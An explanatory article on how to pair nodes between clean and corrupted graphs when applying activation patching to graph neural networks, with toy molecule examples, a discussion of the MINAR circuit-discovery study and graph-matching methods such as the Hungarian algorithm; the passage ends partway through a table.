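# Pairing nodes between clean and corrupted graphs for activation patching

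## Why must nodes be paired before activations can be patched?

Activation patching is a method in mechanistic interpretability for finding out which internal values of a neural network a behaviour depends on. A researcher runs the network on one input, copies some of the values it computes, writes them into a run on a second input and observes the effect on the output. Most researchers who use the method work on language models, which take sequences of text as input. Some networks instead take graphs, which are sets of nodes connected by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. To patch one of these networks, the researcher has to decide which node of one graph supplies values to which node of the other. In sentences, word order usually shows which positions correspond. Graph nodes have no such order, and two reasonable ways of pairing them can lead to opposite conclusions about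 the same network.

### Three runs, two directions

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt that shows the behaviour under study, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter stores its activations, the model's internal vectors. In the corrupted run, the model reads an altered prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and the experimenter records the output. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted prompt again, and the experimenter overwrites one activation with its value from the clean run. If the model now produces "Paris", and did not in the corrupted run, the patched component is probably important for the answer.

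To compare patches one needs a number. Let M be some scalar measure of the output, such as the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". Then

effect = M(patched run) − M(the same run without the patch)

Zhang and Nanda divide this by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), subtracts in the other order, which changes only the sign.

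Every patch copies an activation from a source to a destination. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run, as above, is called denoising, and copying corrupted activations into the clean run is called noising. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, argue that the two tests are not symmetric. Denoising shows whether the patched activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising shows whether they are necessary for it.

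They illustrate this with a component C that reads from two others, A and B. If C needs both A and B to be right, denoising A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, but noising A alone breaks it. If C needs only one of them to be right, noising A alone doesn't break the behaviour, because B is still clean, but denoising A alone restores it. Patching single components in only one direction can therefore miss both A and B.

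Heimersheim and Nanda also stress that a patch reveals only the parts of a model that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" can locate the parts that deal with the landmark, but not the parts that register that the sentence is in English, since both sentences are. This matters for graphs because the difference between two graphs depends on which nodes one compares.

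*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, lists four ingredients of a practical patching experiment: a clean input, a corrupted input, an internal site to patch and a scalar measure. That list is nearly complete for text, but an experiment on graphs also needs a rule for pairing the nodes of the clean input with those of the corrupted input.

### Networks that read graphs

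Most graph networks work by message passing, a scheme that Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, abstracted from at least eight earlier models. Every node holds a vector. In each layer a node gathers a message from each of its neighbours, adds the messages up, and uses the total to update its own vector. Write h_l(v) for the activation of node v after layer l, and e_uv for whatever the input specifies about the edge between u and v, such as the type of a chemical bond. One layer then does two things:

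m(v) = sum of M_l(h_l(v), h_l(u), e_uv) over all neighbours u of v

h_{l+1}(v) = U_l(h_l(v), m(v))

Here M_l and U_l are learned functions shared by all nodes (M_l is unrelated to the output measure M), and the initial value h_0(v) is the node's input features. Bahi (2026) explains in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that a mean or a maximum can replace the sum, as long as the result does not depend on the order of the neighbours.

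One layer brings in information from a node's immediate neighbours, a second adds their neighbours, and so on. An activation after layer l therefore summarises everything within l steps of its node, so copying it also copies some information about the node's surroundings.

Because nodes share the same functions, a single neuron has as many activations as the input graph has nodes, as *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) points out in adapting patching methods to graph networks. Specifying what to copy therefore requires naming a node in both the source and the destination, as well as a layer and a neuron.

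The network's final output can be node-level or graph-level. A node-level output gives a value for each node. *Everything is Connected* (Veličković, 2023) includes the example of predicting the function of each protein in a network of interacting proteins. A graph-level output gives one value for the whole graph, such as the toxicity of a molecule, which the network computes after pooling the node vectors, often by adding them.

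To feed a graph to a computer, somebody has to list its nodes in some order. Veličković calls this order an arbitrary choice, and graph networks respect that by being equivariant: renumbering the input nodes renumbers the activations in the same way and changes nothing else. In symbols, let X be the table of node features, one row per node, and A the table that records which nodes share an edge. Let P be a matrix that reorders rows, and F the network up to some layer. Equivariance is the requirement

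F(PX, PAPᵀ) = P F(X, A)

for every P. A graph-level output G satisfies the stronger condition of invariance, G(PX, PAPᵀ) = G(X, A). It follows, as Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues (2021) note in *Geometric Deep Learning*, that two graphs which differ only in their numbering produce identical outputs.

A toy layer makes all of this easy to follow by hand. Each node holds a single number, and

new value = 2 × own value + sum of neighbours' values

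A carbon atom starts at 1 and any other atom at 2. In the general formula, each message is the neighbour's value, and the update doubles the node's own value and adds the total of the messages.

The clean graph is ethanol without its hydrogens, a chain a-b-c of two carbons and an oxygen. The corrupted graph is 1-propanol, also without hydrogens, a chain p-q-r-s with one more carbon. The example is invented, and its numbers come from arithmetic, not a trained network.

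| Node | Atom | Starting value | Value after layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | carbon | 1 | 2×1 + 1 = 3 |
| b | carbon | 1 | 2×1 + 1 + 2 = 5 |
| c | oxygen | 2 | 2×2 + 1 = 5 |
| p | carbon | 1 | 2×1 + 1 = 3 |
| q | carbon | 1 | 2×1 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
| r | carbon | 1 | 2×1 + 1 + 2 = 5 |
| s | oxygen | 2 | 2×2 + 1 = 5 |

### Why a token's position will do and a node's index will not

A language model splits its prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one activation per token at each layer. When researchers patch "position 3", they copy the activation from the third token of one prompt to the third token of the other. This pairs tokens by position, though few people describe it as a choice. The pairing works because word order is part of the input, so moving a word changes the sentence.

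Veličković shows that the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, is essentially a graph network in which every token is a neighbour of every other, so the architecture alone does not explain the difference. Language models also receive each token's position as part of their input, which the graph does not provide. The model itself can therefore use position 3, which refers to the same place in both prompts.

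Token positions in the clean and corrupted prompts correspond only because experimenters design the prompts that way. Zhang and Nanda replace key tokens with similar ones that take up the same number of positions. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) describes corrupted prompts that keep the format and length of the clean ones, so that any change in the output can be attributed to the altered information.

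Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, ran into the limit of this. They studied how language models recover from damaged prompts, and damaged them in four ways: deleting words, replacing words, scrambling spellings and inserting irrelevant sentences. In their pretrained models they could patch only the replacements and the misspellings, because the method needs the tokens of both prompts to line up. (Prompts of unequal length call for some further device, such as the matched spans of tokens that Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) define in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*.)

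Their main patching result also shows how much can depend on the correspondence. In a ten-layer model trained on number sequences, patching a corrupted position at the first layer had about 20 times the effect of patching an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching the uncorrupted positions had the larger effect. This result concerns where in the input an effect is located, so it would mean little if the positions in the two runs did not correspond.

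An equivariant network has no access to a node's index, which is its row number in the data file. The index can be mistaken for a position because the software stores activations in rows and will copy row 1 to row 1 without raising an error. Bahi describes functions that depend on node order as modelling an artefact of how somebody stored the data, and the same objection applies to a patching experiment that pairs nodes by index.

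Copying activations by row number makes the patch depend on the order in which a file lists the atoms, as the toy molecules show. Chemists can write ethanol in the common SMILES notation as CCO or OCC, and software typically numbers atoms in the order it reads them. Suppose the propanol file has the order p, q, r, s. If the ethanol file has the order a, b, c, copying by row number pairs a with p, b with q and c with r, and the layer-1 values of a, b and c change by 0, −1 and 0. If the ethanol file has the order c, b, a, copying by row number pairs c with p, b with q and a with r, and the values of a, b and c change by +2, −1 and −2. Without a patch, the network gives exactly the same output for both ethanol files, so the two patches differ only because of the atom order.

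Equal row numbers reliably identify the same node only if somebody made the corrupted graph by editing the clean file and left the surviving rows in place. The pairing then comes from the editing history, which the index records.

### What a pairing is

Let V be the nodes of the clean graph and V′ the nodes of the corrupted graph. A pairing is a function f that assigns to each clean node either one corrupted node or the value "none", and never assigns the same corrupted node twice. Write h_l for activations in the clean run and h'_l for activations in the corrupted run. A noising patch at layer l and node v is then the instruction

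replace h_l(v) by h'_l(f(v))

after which the remaining layers run as usual on the clean graph, with the clean graph's edges.

The experiment can be run backwards because no corrupted node is used twice. Denoising replaces h'_l(w) with h_l(v), where w is a corrupted node and v is its clean partner, so f(v) = w. If two clean nodes shared the partner w, there would be two values to write into it and no rule for choosing between them. When f(v) is "none", there is no corrupted value to copy into v, and the experimenter needs some other policy.

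A pairing in this sense attaches to nodes, not to their row numbers. If someone renumbers either graph but keeps the same nodes paired, equivariance guarantees that every effect stays the same, which copying by row number did not guarantee.

The definition allows many pairings. Between ethanol's three nodes and propanol's four there are 73, of which 24 give every clean node a partner. The molecules that Gilmer and colleagues used have up to nine atoms other than hydrogen, and two nine-atom molecules allow 362,880 pairings even if every node must have a partner. A rule based on the chemistry would discard nearly all of these, though it can still leave ties where a molecule is symmetric.

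He et al. explicitly require that each corrupted input can be aligned with its clean input. They change only the features, not the nodes or edges, so each node in the clean graph pairs with the same node in the corrupted graph. Changing features alone cannot turn ethanol into propanol, because propanol has one more node.

### How the pairing decides where an effect appears

Suppose a researcher noises node a after layer 1. In the clean run, a holds 3. If its partner is p, which also holds 3, the patch replaces 3 with 3 and changes nothing. If its partner is q, which holds 4, the patch raises a by 1. Either is a plausible match for a. Both are carbon atoms, and p sits at the end of its chain, as a does, while q is two bonds away from the oxygen, as a is.

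The full set of possible changes, with the layer-1 values in brackets, is small enough to write out:

| | from p (3) | from q (4) | from r (5) | from s (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| into a (3) | 0 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| into b (5) | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| into c (5) | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A pairing is a choice of cells from this table, with at most one in each row and column. Copying from s into b has zero effect because their values happen to be equal, even though s is an oxygen and b is a carbon. The vectors in a real network would be less likely to match by accident, but a patch that has no effect still doesn't prove that the pairing is sensible.

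The nonzero entries pose a separate problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a transplanted value may be incompatible with its new context. The 4 at q comes from a carbon between two other carbons, and ethanol has no such atom. Patching the 4 into a gives the second layer a number that occurred nowhere in the clean run, so part of the resulting effect may reflect the mismatch.

The whole molecule can be paired by counting from either end. Counting from the carbon end pairs a with p, b with q, and c with r, so only b changes, by −1. Counting from the oxygen end pairs a with q, b with r, and c with s, so only a changes, by +1.

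A second toy layer carries these changes through to the graph-level output, which we define as the sum of all node values after that layer. For ethanol, the values are 11, 18 and 15, which sum to 44. For propanol, they are 10, 16, 19 and 15, which sum to 60.

| Pairing | Effect of noising a | Effect of noising b | Effect of noising c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted from the carbon end | 0 | −4 | 0 |
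| Counted from the oxygen end | +3 | 0 | 0 |

With the first pairing, a researcher who patches one node at a time would report that the difference between the molecules acts through the middle atom, and that the patch lowers the output to 40, further from propanol's 60. With the second, the same researcher would report that the difference acts through the end carbon, and that the patch raises the output to 47, closer to propanol's.

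The disagreement between the pairings can be greater when the output is a value at a single node. Let the output be the value at the oxygen, c, after the second layer, which is 15 in the clean run. Under the first pairing, noising b lowers it to 14. Under the second, no single-node patch affects it, because only the activation at a changes. Node a is two bonds away from c, and the one remaining layer can carry the change across only one bond.

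## When can each node simply be paired with itself?

Ethanol and propanol have no obvious pairing because they are separate molecules of different sizes. The problem is much easier if the experimenter makes the corrupted graph by editing the clean one, without adding or removing nodes. The two graphs then share one node set, V = V′, and every node can be its own partner:

f(v) = v for every v in V

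Each node can be paired with itself (identity pairing) as long as it keeps its index or some other permanent label. The experimenter may then change the node features, the edge features (such as bond types or road lengths) or the edges themselves. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends inputs that differ in a controlled way, and a small edit of this sort is among the most controlled graph corruptions.

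Suppose the edit turns ethanol's oxygen into a carbon, which gives propane. All three atoms now start at 1. After the first toy layer, a, b and c hold 3, 4 and 3, compared with 3, 5 and 5 in ethanol. Noising them one at a time changes ethanol's output of 44 by 0, −4 and −6. Propane's output is 34, so the three effects add up to exactly the difference between the two molecules' outputs.

They add up only because the toy network is linear. Even without linearity, if the two graphs differ only in their node features, noising all the nodes together reproduces the corrupted output, provided each layer takes input only from the layer before it. This is because the remaining layers receive the corrupted vectors on the same edges.

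Identity pairing also confines the differences after layer l to the nodes within l steps of the edit, which is why a, two bonds from the oxygen, still holds 3 after one layer. Outside that region the source and destination activations are equal, and a patch does nothing. (Positional encodings, extra features computed from the whole graph, can break this rule when the edges change.)

### How MINAR uses identity pairing

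He and colleagues released MINAR in February 2026. To their knowledge, it is the first attempt to automate circuit discovery in graph networks. A circuit is a small part of a network's computation graph that is responsible for some behaviour. In MINAR's computation graph, every neuron is a node, and an edge joins two neurons if one feeds the other. Calling these edges connections distinguishes them from the edges of the input graph.

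Patching each connection separately would take one run of the network per connection. He and colleagues instead use attribution patching, an approximation that needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of inputs. It multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by the slope of a loss. In a graph network this gives a separate score at every node of the input graph, and He and colleagues take the mean. For a connection from neuron i to neuron j,

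score(i, j) = (1/|V|) × sum over v in V of [h'_i(v) − h_i(v)] × g_j(v)

Here h_i(v) and h'_i(v) are neuron i's activations at node v in the clean and corrupted runs. The factor g_j(v) is the gradient, with respect to neuron j, of a loss that compares the network's outputs at v on the two graphs. The pairing therefore affects both the difference of activations and the loss. Under another pairing f, both would compare v with f(v).

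Averaging over nodes produces a ranking of connections inside the network, but it no longer shows at which nodes they matter. He et al. then average over many graph pairs and take the absolute value last, so positive and negative scores can cancel.

They also use a slower variant that measures the slope at several points (20 in most of their experiments) on a straight line between the clean and corrupted inputs. They find those points by interpolating every node and edge feature. A graph halfway between two others is easy to define if both have the same nodes and edges. If an edge exists in only one of them, the experimenter has to decide what it means for that edge to be half present.

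MINAR builds a circuit by taking the highest-scoring connections one at a time and adding the best-scoring complete path from input to output through each. The result is a working subnetwork in which every connection lies on a path from input to output, and He and colleagues can run it alone or delete it from the network.

### The shortest-path study

Their main test case is a two-layer network trained to compute distances from a source node. The classical method for this is the Bellman-Ford algorithm, in which each node v keeps an estimate d(v) and repeatedly applies

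new d(v) = minimum of d(u) + w(u, v) over all neighbours u of v

where w(u, v) is the length of the edge and v counts as its own neighbour. The source starts at 0 and every other node at 1,000, a stand-in for infinity. He and colleagues trained the network on graphs of at most six nodes, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero, and tested it on graphs of up to 200.

Each corrupted graph kept all its nodes and edges, but had every edge length set to zero and the source feature flipped, so that the source started at 1,000 and the other nodes at 0. MINAR identified 10 of the network's 18,240 connections, the same minimal circuit that an earlier theoretical analysis had predicted. Those 10 connections alone gave a test loss of 0.0545, slightly better than the full network's 0.0578. Removing them raised the loss to about 21,870.

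A second network learned both distances and reachability (whether any path leads from the source to a node). MINAR found a circuit of 11 connections out of 18,432, nearly the same as the distance circuit. As a shortcut, the network multiplied its internal distance value by −0.2927 and added 2.6463, so that nodes with a very large distance came out as unreachable. Accuracy on the test graphs was perfect, so the shortcut was visible only in the circuit.

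These results are strong evidence about the circuits, since testing them by keeping or deleting connections requires no corrupted graph. They are weaker evidence about the pairing, because ranking connections by the size of their weights, which involves neither a corrupted graph nor a pairing, recovered the same ten connections.

The choice of corruption weakens the evidence further. Take a path s-u-t with edge lengths 2 and 3, and run the algorithm itself by hand:

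| | s | u | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, start | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clean, after step 1 | 0 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Clean, after step 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Corrupted, start | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, after step 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, after step 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After one step, every node in the corrupted graph holds 0, so patching any of them into u writes 0. To the extent that the trained network follows the algorithm, the pairing matters only at the input, where the source node differs from the others.

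### Seven tasks and one kind of corruption

He and colleagues next trained a single network with 99,712 connections on seven graph algorithms, including breadth-first search, depth-first search and minimum spanning trees. They corrupted 128 new graphs of 16 nodes each by setting every input feature to zero, and compared the circuits for the different tasks. When circuits contained less than 1% of the connections, those for the three tasks that use edge lengths overlapped strongly, as did those for depth-first search and two tasks whose standard solutions rely on it.

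The pairing matters even less here. With F a small learned network, W a learned matrix, and ReLU the function that replaces negative numbers by zero, each layer computes

new h(v) = F(h(v) + maximum of ReLU(h(u) + W e_uv) over all neighbours u of v)

If zeroing the features leaves every node with the same starting vector x and every edge with the same vector e, the node update becomes F(x + ReLU(x + We)) for every node that has a neighbour. These nodes stay identical to each other in every layer, however many neighbours each has. Any pairing would then give the same activation differences in the score. MINAR shows that attribution patching can find circuits in graph networks, but a poor pairing would have done little harm in these experiments.

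Some earlier work on graph networks copied activations without needing a pairing. *Introducing Expertise Logic into Graph Representation Learning from A Causal Perspective* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2023) and *Introducing Diminutive Causal Structure into Graph Representation Learning* (Gao, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) used this copying, under the name "interchange interventions", to train networks rather than diagnose them.

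One experiment in the 2024 work selected the nodes where two patterns in a synthetic graph join and trained the network to recognise these junctions with probability 1. It then replaced half of the selected features with those of other, randomly chosen nodes and trained the network to output 0.5. The features were averaged before the prediction, so it didn't matter which node received which replacement. On one synthetic benchmark, accuracy rose from 43.0% to 47.3% with this interchange step, and to 45.1% with ordinary random negative examples instead.

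### What a change of features cannot isolate

Two of the seven tasks, finding articulation points and finding bridges, depend only on the graph's structure. An articulation point is a node whose removal would disconnect the graph, and a bridge is an edge whose removal would do so. He et al. give the network only the edges and a position for each node, which is a number between 0 and 1 that serves as a label. Their corruption removes the positions but keeps the edges, so the correct answers are the same for the clean and corrupted graphs.

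How the network combines messages determines what such a comparison can reveal. In a network that adds them, like the toy, the edges still affect the node values when all nodes have the same features. If all three atoms of a chain start at 1, the ends still get 3 and the middle gets 4. Both runs would therefore reflect the graph's structure, and any component that responded to it identically in both would cancel out of the difference.

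He and colleagues' network takes a maximum instead, and by the formula above, it can't distinguish nodes without their positions. The corruption therefore both removes the labels and hides the edges. A connection may score highly because it reads positions or because it uses them to compute something about the graph's structure. In both kinds of network, corrupting only the features fails to isolate the connections that respond to the edges.

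The circuits for the three tasks that use edge lengths overlap strongly, but He and colleagues corrupted all three in the same way, by removing the source, positions and lengths. The articulation-point and bridge tasks also share one corruption. Some of the overlap may therefore come from a shared response to the missing features. Depth-first search supports He and colleagues' interpretation, since they corrupted it in the same way as breadth-first search, yet its circuit resembles those of the two structural tasks.

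A cleaner experiment would change only the edges. In the path 1-2-3-4, nodes 2 and 3 are articulation points. Adding an edge from 4 to 1 turns the path into a ring, which has no articulation points. All four nodes keep their positions, so each can still be paired with itself, and the correct answer changes only at nodes 2 and 3. In an appendix on designing corrupted data, He and colleagues raise the possibility of perturbing the graph structure, particularly for these two tasks.

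### Graphs as sequences of tokens

Shin, Jeong and Han (2026) also studied structural tasks in *Discovering Mechanisms in Tokenized Graph Transformers*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They trained a transformer that reads a graph as a list of tokens, one for each node and one for each edge, to count a node's neighbours, detect whether a node lies on a ring, and predict shortest-path distances. Using activation patching and other methods, they found signs that early attention heads assemble information about which nodes are adjacent, and that a single head in the middle of the network then does something like a breadth-first search.

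The conference abstract of *Discovering Mechanisms in Tokenized Graph Transformers* adds that the model solves ring membership by gathering evidence from nodes outside rings, without a circuit for detecting cycles. Neither published abstract describes how the clean and corrupted graphs were formed or how their tokens were matched, so the patching results cannot be attributed to identity pairing or any other pairing rule.

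Unlike a message-passing network, a model of this design typically gives each node an identifier vector and marks each edge token with the identifiers of its two ends. If a node's identifier differs between the clean and corrupted runs, a patch copies the other run's identifier with the rest of the activation, and later heads may use it to attend to the wrong edges. When Shin and colleagues trained on shuffled node orders, heads became more specialised than under a fixed order. Such training discourages reliance on a particular numbering, but an activation from any single run can still contain that run's identifiers.

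Edge tokens need partners too. The number of neighbours depends only on the graph's edges, so the experimenter has to change an edge to change the right answer. Deleting an edge removes a token from the sequence, but moving one end of it to a different node keeps the number of tokens the same. Every node token, and every edge token except the moved one, then still has an exact counterpart.

When a language model reads about a graph in text, pairing by position becomes possible again. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) gives Llama-3.1-8B sequences of 1,400 tokens that come from either a grid or a ring, and patches only the final token. The normalised effect rises from 0.60 at layer 16 to 0.99 at layer 30. Near-complete recovery that late is unsurprising, because the model has 32 layers and predicts the next token from the patched position.

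In a second, more informative measurement, patching in late layers also raised the scores of true neighbours whose edge to the final token had not appeared in the corrupted text. The copied activation therefore seems to carry some information about the clean graph beyond the edges in the corrupted prompt. Pairing the final tokens determines where to write the activation, but which nodes count as neighbours still depends on whether the graph is a grid or a ring.

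### Same node or same role?

Rewiring a graph can give the same node a different function. Ignoring hydrogens, ethanol and dimethyl ether each have two carbons and one oxygen. Ethanol is the chain a-b-c, with the oxygen, c, at the end. Moving one end of the a-b bond from b to c gives the ether, a-c-b, with the oxygen in the middle. Under the toy rule, the ether's a, b and c hold 4, 4 and 6 after one layer, and its final output is 48.

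Identity pairing matches each atom with itself. A pairing by role matches the middle of one chain with the middle of the other, so that b receives from c and c receives from b. (The ether's two carbons are interchangeable, and either could partner either end.) Noising ethanol after the first layer gives:

| Pairing | Effect at a | Effect at b | Effect at c | Output with all three patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
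| Same atom | +3 | −4 | +3 | 46 |
| Same place in the chain | +3 | +4 | −3 | 48 |

The effects at b and c change sign depending on the pairing. With identity pairing, b's vector falls from 5 to 4 because that carbon has lost a neighbour. With role pairing, it rises from 5 to 6 because an oxygen occupies the middle of the chain.

The last column differs because the pairing determines whether the two graphs differ in features or in structure. Under role pairing, the molecules have the same edges and differ only in the atoms at two places in the chain, so patching everything reproduces the ether's 48. Under identity pairing, the atoms are the same but a bond has moved. The second layer still uses ethanol's bonds, so patching everything gives 46, which is neither molecule's value.

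Both pairings are valid, but they suit different questions. Identity pairing suits questions about a particular node, such as how the network's treatment of one atom depends on its bonds. Role pairing suits questions about a role, such as whether some component of the network handles the middle of a chain regardless of which atom is there. If a researcher rewires a graph and pairs nodes by index, the results concern particular atoms, so it would be a mistake to report them as findings about "the middle atom".

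Researchers already pair by role in language models. Haklay and colleagues label stretches of text by their function, so "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject, even though they share no words and differ in length.

Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues did something similar in *Two Stages of Folding* (2026), using models that predict how a protein folds. They patched between different proteins, where no residue (one amino acid in the chain) has an identical counterpart. They therefore located a hairpin in one protein and a helix in the other, aligned the positions within the two motifs, and copied regions of 15 to 20 residues. Patching the whole main section of the model made the receiving region adopt the donor's shape in about 40% of roughly 10,000 attempts.

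The models in that study also hold a vector for every pair of residues. If f maps each residue to its partner in the donor, the vector for (i, j) is replaced with the donor's vector for (f(i), f(j)). A graph network that keeps activations for edges needs the same rule. By default, Lu and colleagues copied only the vectors for which both residues lay inside the motif. Also copying those with one residue inside the motif and one outside kept the patch effective in later layers, where the model had few layers left to fit the new motif to its surroundings.

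The 40% success rate shows that role pairing can carry a function from one input to another. The failures are harder to interpret, because the donor's vectors may not have suited their new surroundings or the alignment may have been poor. Lu and colleagues ran their layer-by-layer tests on the roughly 4,000 successful pairs, then repeated them on all pairs. Success rates fell, but the order of events inside the models stayed the same, so that order does not depend on selecting the successful pairs.

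### When the index no longer identifies the node

Even where identity pairing is the right choice, software can break it by renumbering the nodes. Graph libraries usually process several graphs at once by merging them into one large graph, with no edges between the parts, and numbering all the nodes consecutively. For their seven tasks, He and colleagues used batches of 32 graphs. With 16 nodes per graph, a batch has 512 rows, one per node. Counting from 0, node 5 of the tenth graph is in row 9 × 16 + 5 = 149. If the clean and corrupted batches list their graphs in different orders, row 149 can belong to unrelated graphs in the two batches.

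Many chemistry pipelines convert each molecule to a standard SMILES string. The order of atoms in that string depends on the whole molecule, so replacing one atom can renumber others that the experimenter didn't change.

Removing edges can also break this pairing, because it can leave a node with no edges. Suppose the clean graph is the path 0-1-2-3-4 and the experimenter deletes both edges at node 2. A program that builds its node list from the edge list will drop node 2 and renumber nodes 3 and 4 as 2 and 3. Copying by row then gives clean node 2 the activation of the original node 3, gives clean node 3 that of the original node 4, and leaves clean node 4 without a source. In a batch, the missing row also shifts the rows of every later graph.

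In text, Garg and Beck excluded any example whose clean and corrupted versions had different numbers of tokens. Comparing node counts would detect the dropped node, but not reordered atoms or shuffled batches. It is safer to give each node a permanent label before any edit, carry that label and a graph label through every processing step, and use both to look up each node's partner. The labels must stay out of the network's input features, or they become part of its computation.

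## How can nodes be paired by their features?

Identity pairing doesn't work for ethanol and propanol, because their atoms have no shared history. A researcher can still compare the atoms' features, such as their element, number of bonds and surroundings. The researcher gives each pair of a clean node v and a corrupted node w a dissimilarity score c(v, w), which is low if the two are alike, and looks for the pairing with the lowest total score. These methods come from research on graph matching. No published patching experiment appears to use them, so the claims below about their effects on patching rest on derivation and worked examples.

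### The cheapest pairing

Suppose for now that both graphs have n nodes and every node needs a partner. The linear assignment problem is to find the one-to-one pairing f with the smallest value of

total cost = sum of c(v, f(v)) over all v in V

The problem is linear in the sense that the cost of one pair doesn't depend on the other pairs.

Pairing each node in turn with its lowest-cost available partner can miss the pairing with the lowest total cost. In the table below, x1, x2 and x3 are clean nodes, y1, y2 and y3 are corrupted nodes, and the second column lists the costs. Going down the rows, x1 is paired with y1 at a cost of 1, x2 must then be paired with y2 at 5, and x3 is paired with y3 at 1, for a total of 7. Pairing x1 with y2 and x2 with y1 instead would lower the total to 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.

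| Clean node | Costs for y1, y2, y3 | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1, 2, 9 | 0, 1, 8 | 0, 0, 8 |
| x2 | 1, 5, 9 | 0, 4, 8 | 0, 3, 8 |
| x3 | 9, 9, 1 | 8, 8, 0 | 8, 7, 0 |

The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the optimum without trying every pairing:

1. Subtract the smallest entry of each row from that row. Here this takes 1 from each row. Both x1 and x2 now have their only zero at y1, so they can't both have a zero-cost partner.
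2. Subtract the smallest entry of each column from that column. Only the column for y2 changes, by 1, and x1 gains a second zero there.
3. Look for a set of zeros with exactly one in each row and column. There is one: x1 with y2, x2 with y1, and x3 with y3.

The subtractions also prove that the answer is optimal. Every complete pairing uses one entry from each row and one from each column, so the subtractions lowered every pairing's total by the same amount, 3 + 1 = 4. No remaining entry is negative, so no pairing's original total can be less than 4, and the pairing made of zeros had an original total of exactly 4.

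With other matrices, step 3 may fail. The algorithm then covers all the zeros with as few row and column lines as possible. It subtracts the smallest uncovered entry, δ, from every uncovered entry, adds δ wherever two lines cross, and repeats step 3. If k lines covered the zeros, this raises the proven minimum by δ × (n − k), which is positive because k is less than n whenever step 3 fails.

*Linear Sum Assignment with Edition* (Bougleux and Brun, 2018) states that the running time grows as n³ for two graphs of n nodes, and as n²m for graphs of n and m nodes with n ≤ m. In Python, the usual solver is SciPy's *linear_sum_assignment*, which uses a different exact method, a modified Jonker-Volgenant algorithm. It accepts rectangular matrices, and then every node of the smaller graph gets a partner. It returns only one pairing and gives no warning if others are equally good.

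Some researchers use shortcuts on large networks. *GREAT* (2014), which aligns networks edge by edge, found that a greedy choice came within 5% of the optimal method's accuracy in 47% to 73% of cases. Others match each node to its nearest counterpart, which does not guarantee a one-to-one pairing because several nodes can share a counterpart. In *GRASP* (2021), linear assignment was consistently more accurate than nearest matching. For molecules with a few dozen atoms, the exact solution is so fast that there is little reason to use a shortcut.

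### When nodes stay unpaired

So far every node has had to take a partner, however poor. To allow exceptions, the researcher sets a cost del(v) for leaving clean node v unpaired and a cost ins(w) for leaving corrupted node w unpaired. The names stand for deletion and insertion, since a node without a partner is one that an edit would have to delete or insert. The standard method enlarges the n by m cost matrix to n + m rows and n + m columns:

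| | m corrupted nodes | n deletion columns |
|---|---|---|
| **n clean nodes** | c(v, w) | del(v) on the diagonal, ∞ elsewhere |
| **m insertion rows** | ins(w) on the diagonal, ∞ elsewhere | 0 |

Each clean node has its own deletion column, and each corrupted node has its own insertion row. The infinite entries prevent a node from using another node's column or row. The zeros in the last block let unused insertion rows be matched with unused deletion columns without adding to the total. The Hungarian algorithm can then solve the enlarged matrix like any other.

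With one node in each graph, there are only two solutions. Pairing the nodes costs c(v, w) + 0, and leaving them unpaired costs del(v) + ins(w). The nodes therefore stay unpaired if

c(v, w) > del(v) + ins(w)

The same threshold applies in larger graphs. If a solution paired v and w when c(v, w) was above del(v) + ins(w), unpairing them would lower the total cost without affecting any other pair, so the solution could not be optimal. By the same reasoning, if an optimal solution leaves both v and w unpaired, c(v, w) must be at least del(v) + ins(w). But a cost below the threshold doesn't guarantee that v and w will be paired, because pairing either of them with another node may give a lower total.

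Riba, Fischer and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Graph Edit Distance by Graph Neural Networks*, give a frequently used set of costs. Substitution costs α times the distance between the two nodes' label vectors, and deletion and insertion each cost α times a constant τ. Two nodes whose label vectors are more than 2τ apart will therefore not be paired, because deleting one and inserting the other costs less than substituting them.

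A poorly chosen threshold can leave the node that an experiment is about unpaired. For example, replacing the oxygen in ethanol with a carbon gives propane. Suppose the penalty is 3 for mismatched atoms and 1 each for deletion and insertion, which makes the threshold 2. Pairing the oxygen with any carbon exceeds that threshold, so the oxygen stays unpaired, and the experimenter has no corrupted value to patch into the one atom that the edit changed.

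If no pair has a cost above the threshold, a smaller square matrix suffices, with as many rows as the larger graph has nodes. Riba and colleagues mistakenly reverse this condition. Bougleux and Brun avoid the condition by adding one row and one column to the original matrix and letting any number of nodes use them. Their adapted Hungarian algorithm finds the same optimum in time proportional to min(n, m)² × max(n, m), compared with (n + m)³ for the enlarged matrix.

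### What to compare

The solver finds the cheapest pairing for whatever costs it receives, so the result depends on the choice of features. The simplest are the atom itself, its degree (its number of neighbours) and its neighbours' atoms:

| Node | Atom | Degree | Neighbours' atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | carbon | 1 | carbon |
| b | carbon | 2 | carbon, oxygen |
| c | oxygen | 1 | carbon |
| p | carbon | 1 | carbon |
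| q | carbon | 2 | carbon, carbon |
| r | carbon | 2 | carbon, oxygen |
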